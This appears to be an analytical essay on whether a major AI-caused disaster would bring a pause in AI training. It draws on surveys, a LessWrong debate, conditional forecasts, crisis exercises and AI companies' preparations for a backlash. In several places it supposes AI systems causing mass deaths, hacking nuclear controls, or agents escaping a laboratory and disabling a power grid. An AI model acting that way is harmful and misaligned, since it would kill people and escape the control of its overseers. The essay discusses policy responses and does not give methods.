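A survey experiment could estimate how much a disaster would change opinion. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to read a news story about a blackout, caused by an AI system, that killed thousands of people. The other half would read the same story with a storm as the cause. All participants would then be asked whether they support a cap on AI training. Because the death toll is the same in both stories, any difference in support would come from the role of AI.

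Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* describes a simpler survey, in which researchers asked Americans about a six-month pause on training models more capable than GPT-4, gave them information from the media and asked again. The weakness of asking twice is that people may guess what the researchers hope to hear.

Neither design can measure how long an effect lasts unless researchers return to the same people months later. Reading about a catastrophe is also much less upsetting than living through one, so an experiment would probably understate the initial anger.

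### The dispute on LessWrong

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, have argued since at least 2022 over whether a disaster would stop AI research. Some expected little to happen, because governments did little to prepare for the next pandemic even after COVID-19 killed millions. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, the pseudonymous lc (2022) replied that most people see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas an AI disaster would give them a company to blame. lc expected a near shutdown of AI research if the media could blame one laboratory for millions of deaths.

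The post offers two better comparisons than COVID-19: Three Mile Island and the national security response to September 11. Neither is good evidence for a near shutdown, since reactor orders had collapsed before the accident and aircraft design continued after the attacks.

Commenters on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* raised several other objections. Rob Bensinger thought a disaster could plausibly delay or speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and called the title too confident. Another commenter noted that nuclear regulation had mostly spared military programmes, and imagined a government that banned the public from buying AI chips while the laboratories kept working. A third expected a strong response to a large disaster but not to a small one, and thought small ones more likely.

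One commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city. Some experts blame an AI system that hacked the controls, while others blame terrorists or poor security. A year later, there is a fairly convincing case that AI was responsible, but the explosion is no longer news and nobody knows which system did it. The example is far-fetched, but a pathogen designed with AI could leave investigators with similar doubts about whether AI was involved and which system it was.

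When pressed on how a ban would work, lc described restrictions milder than the title suggests. AI companies would face, at the least, approval procedures like those for new drugs and, at most, hurdles like those facing a nuclear fusion start-up. lc conceded this might not slow research much in practice, but expected it to delay advanced AI "a little".

### Guesses about the death toll

Other forum users have guessed how many deaths would force a halt. One recalled hearing a figure of 100,000, another thought an accident that killed a million people would be enough, and a third suggested tens or hundreds of millions. No data support these guesses, and the highest is at least a hundred times the lowest. The 2014 pause in virus research followed incidents that apparently hurt nobody, so it gives little reason to think that any fixed number exists.

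The way people die may affect the political reaction more than the number of deaths. One user guessed that 3,000 Americans killed on camera by humanoid robots would cause more outrage than a million killed by a virus that investigators linked to AI six months later. Another expected the nationality of the victims and the developer to determine the response, and thought the race to build AI might speed up if a Chinese system killed millions of people in Taiwan.

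Two users came close to a proper forecast. One imagined a catastrophe that everyone clearly blamed on AI, with at least a million immediate, graphic deaths in or near the developed world. That user gave a better than 75 percent chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would stop for at least a month, and a better than 50 percent chance that it would stop for at least a year. The other user expected no such halt, even for a month.

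They discussed a $20 bet but first had to define a halt. The sceptic proposed counting a stop to half of the relevant research for three months, which fits the formula given earlier because it equals a full halt of 1.5 months. They disagreed about whether a cap on model size should count. The more optimistic user thought it should, even if theoretical research continued. The sceptic thought stopping training would mean little if some other kind of research was the real bottleneck.

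### Why conditional forecasts are hard to check

Experts have estimated the chance of an AI disaster more often than the reaction to it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study in which 272 researchers estimated a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack that shut down banks for weeks could cause that much damage while killing few people, so the 12 percent covers events that would provoke very different reactions.

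A forecast of the chance of a halt by 2030 combines the chance of a disaster with the strength of the reaction. If the chance of a disaster is 12 percent and half of such disasters would lead to a halt, the chance of a disaster followed by a halt is only 6 percent. Readers might conclude from that figure that governments would do little after a disaster, although they would act half the time. It would be more useful to forecast the chance of a halt *if* a disaster happens, and to specify how long the halt must last and whether it must cover training.

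Forecasters usually improve by checking their predictions against results, but they can't check predictions about the reaction to a major AI disaster unless one happens. They must also choose which precedents to use. A forecaster who relied on the 2014 virus pause would expect a much stronger response than one who relied on AI incidents before 2026.

### What officials might do in an exercise

In a crisis exercise, current or former officials play the people who would be in charge. The organisers give them incomplete reports, add new ones as the crisis develops, and ask for decisions. For example, officials might learn that AI agents had disabled part of the power grid, but not whether a foreign government had sent them. The organisers could tell one group that the agents came from China and another that they had escaped from an American laboratory, then compare whether each group ordered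 American companies to stop training.

A crisis exercise can reveal practical problems that a poll would miss. For example, officials may discover that no agency has clear legal power to order the halt they want. But an exercise is a poor guide to how long a halt would last, because participants face no voters, donors or falling share prices, and it usually ends before anyone has to renew the order. Participants may also choose bolder measures than they would in office because nobody will suffer if they are wrong.

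### Companies prepare for a backlash

In October 2026, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a backlash after a catastrophe, according to an Axios report summarised in Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event*. They feared a cyberattack that would use AI to disrupt banking, internet access, electricity or water. Industry insiders said such an attack could happen within six to twelve months, between April and October 2027, and could lead to calls for strict regulation or even a halt to advanced AI development.

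These executives know better than most people what their models can do in a cyberattack, but they have no special knowledge of how Congress would respond. They also benefit from versions of the warning that give people a reason to buy more AI. For example, the same report mentions that most cybersecurity professionals believe only other AI systems can counter rogue AI.

The companies' preparations could also change the reaction. They were planning for proposals such as mandatory kill switches while trying to shape future AI laws. Legislators tend to turn to proposals that already exist, so a bill the industry could accept might pass in the weeks after an attack, before supporters of a training limit had gathered enough votes.

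In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). After an attack, developers could cite the letter to blame a hospital that had not prepared, while a senator or a victim's lawyer could cite it as proof that the developers knew of the danger and kept training stronger models.
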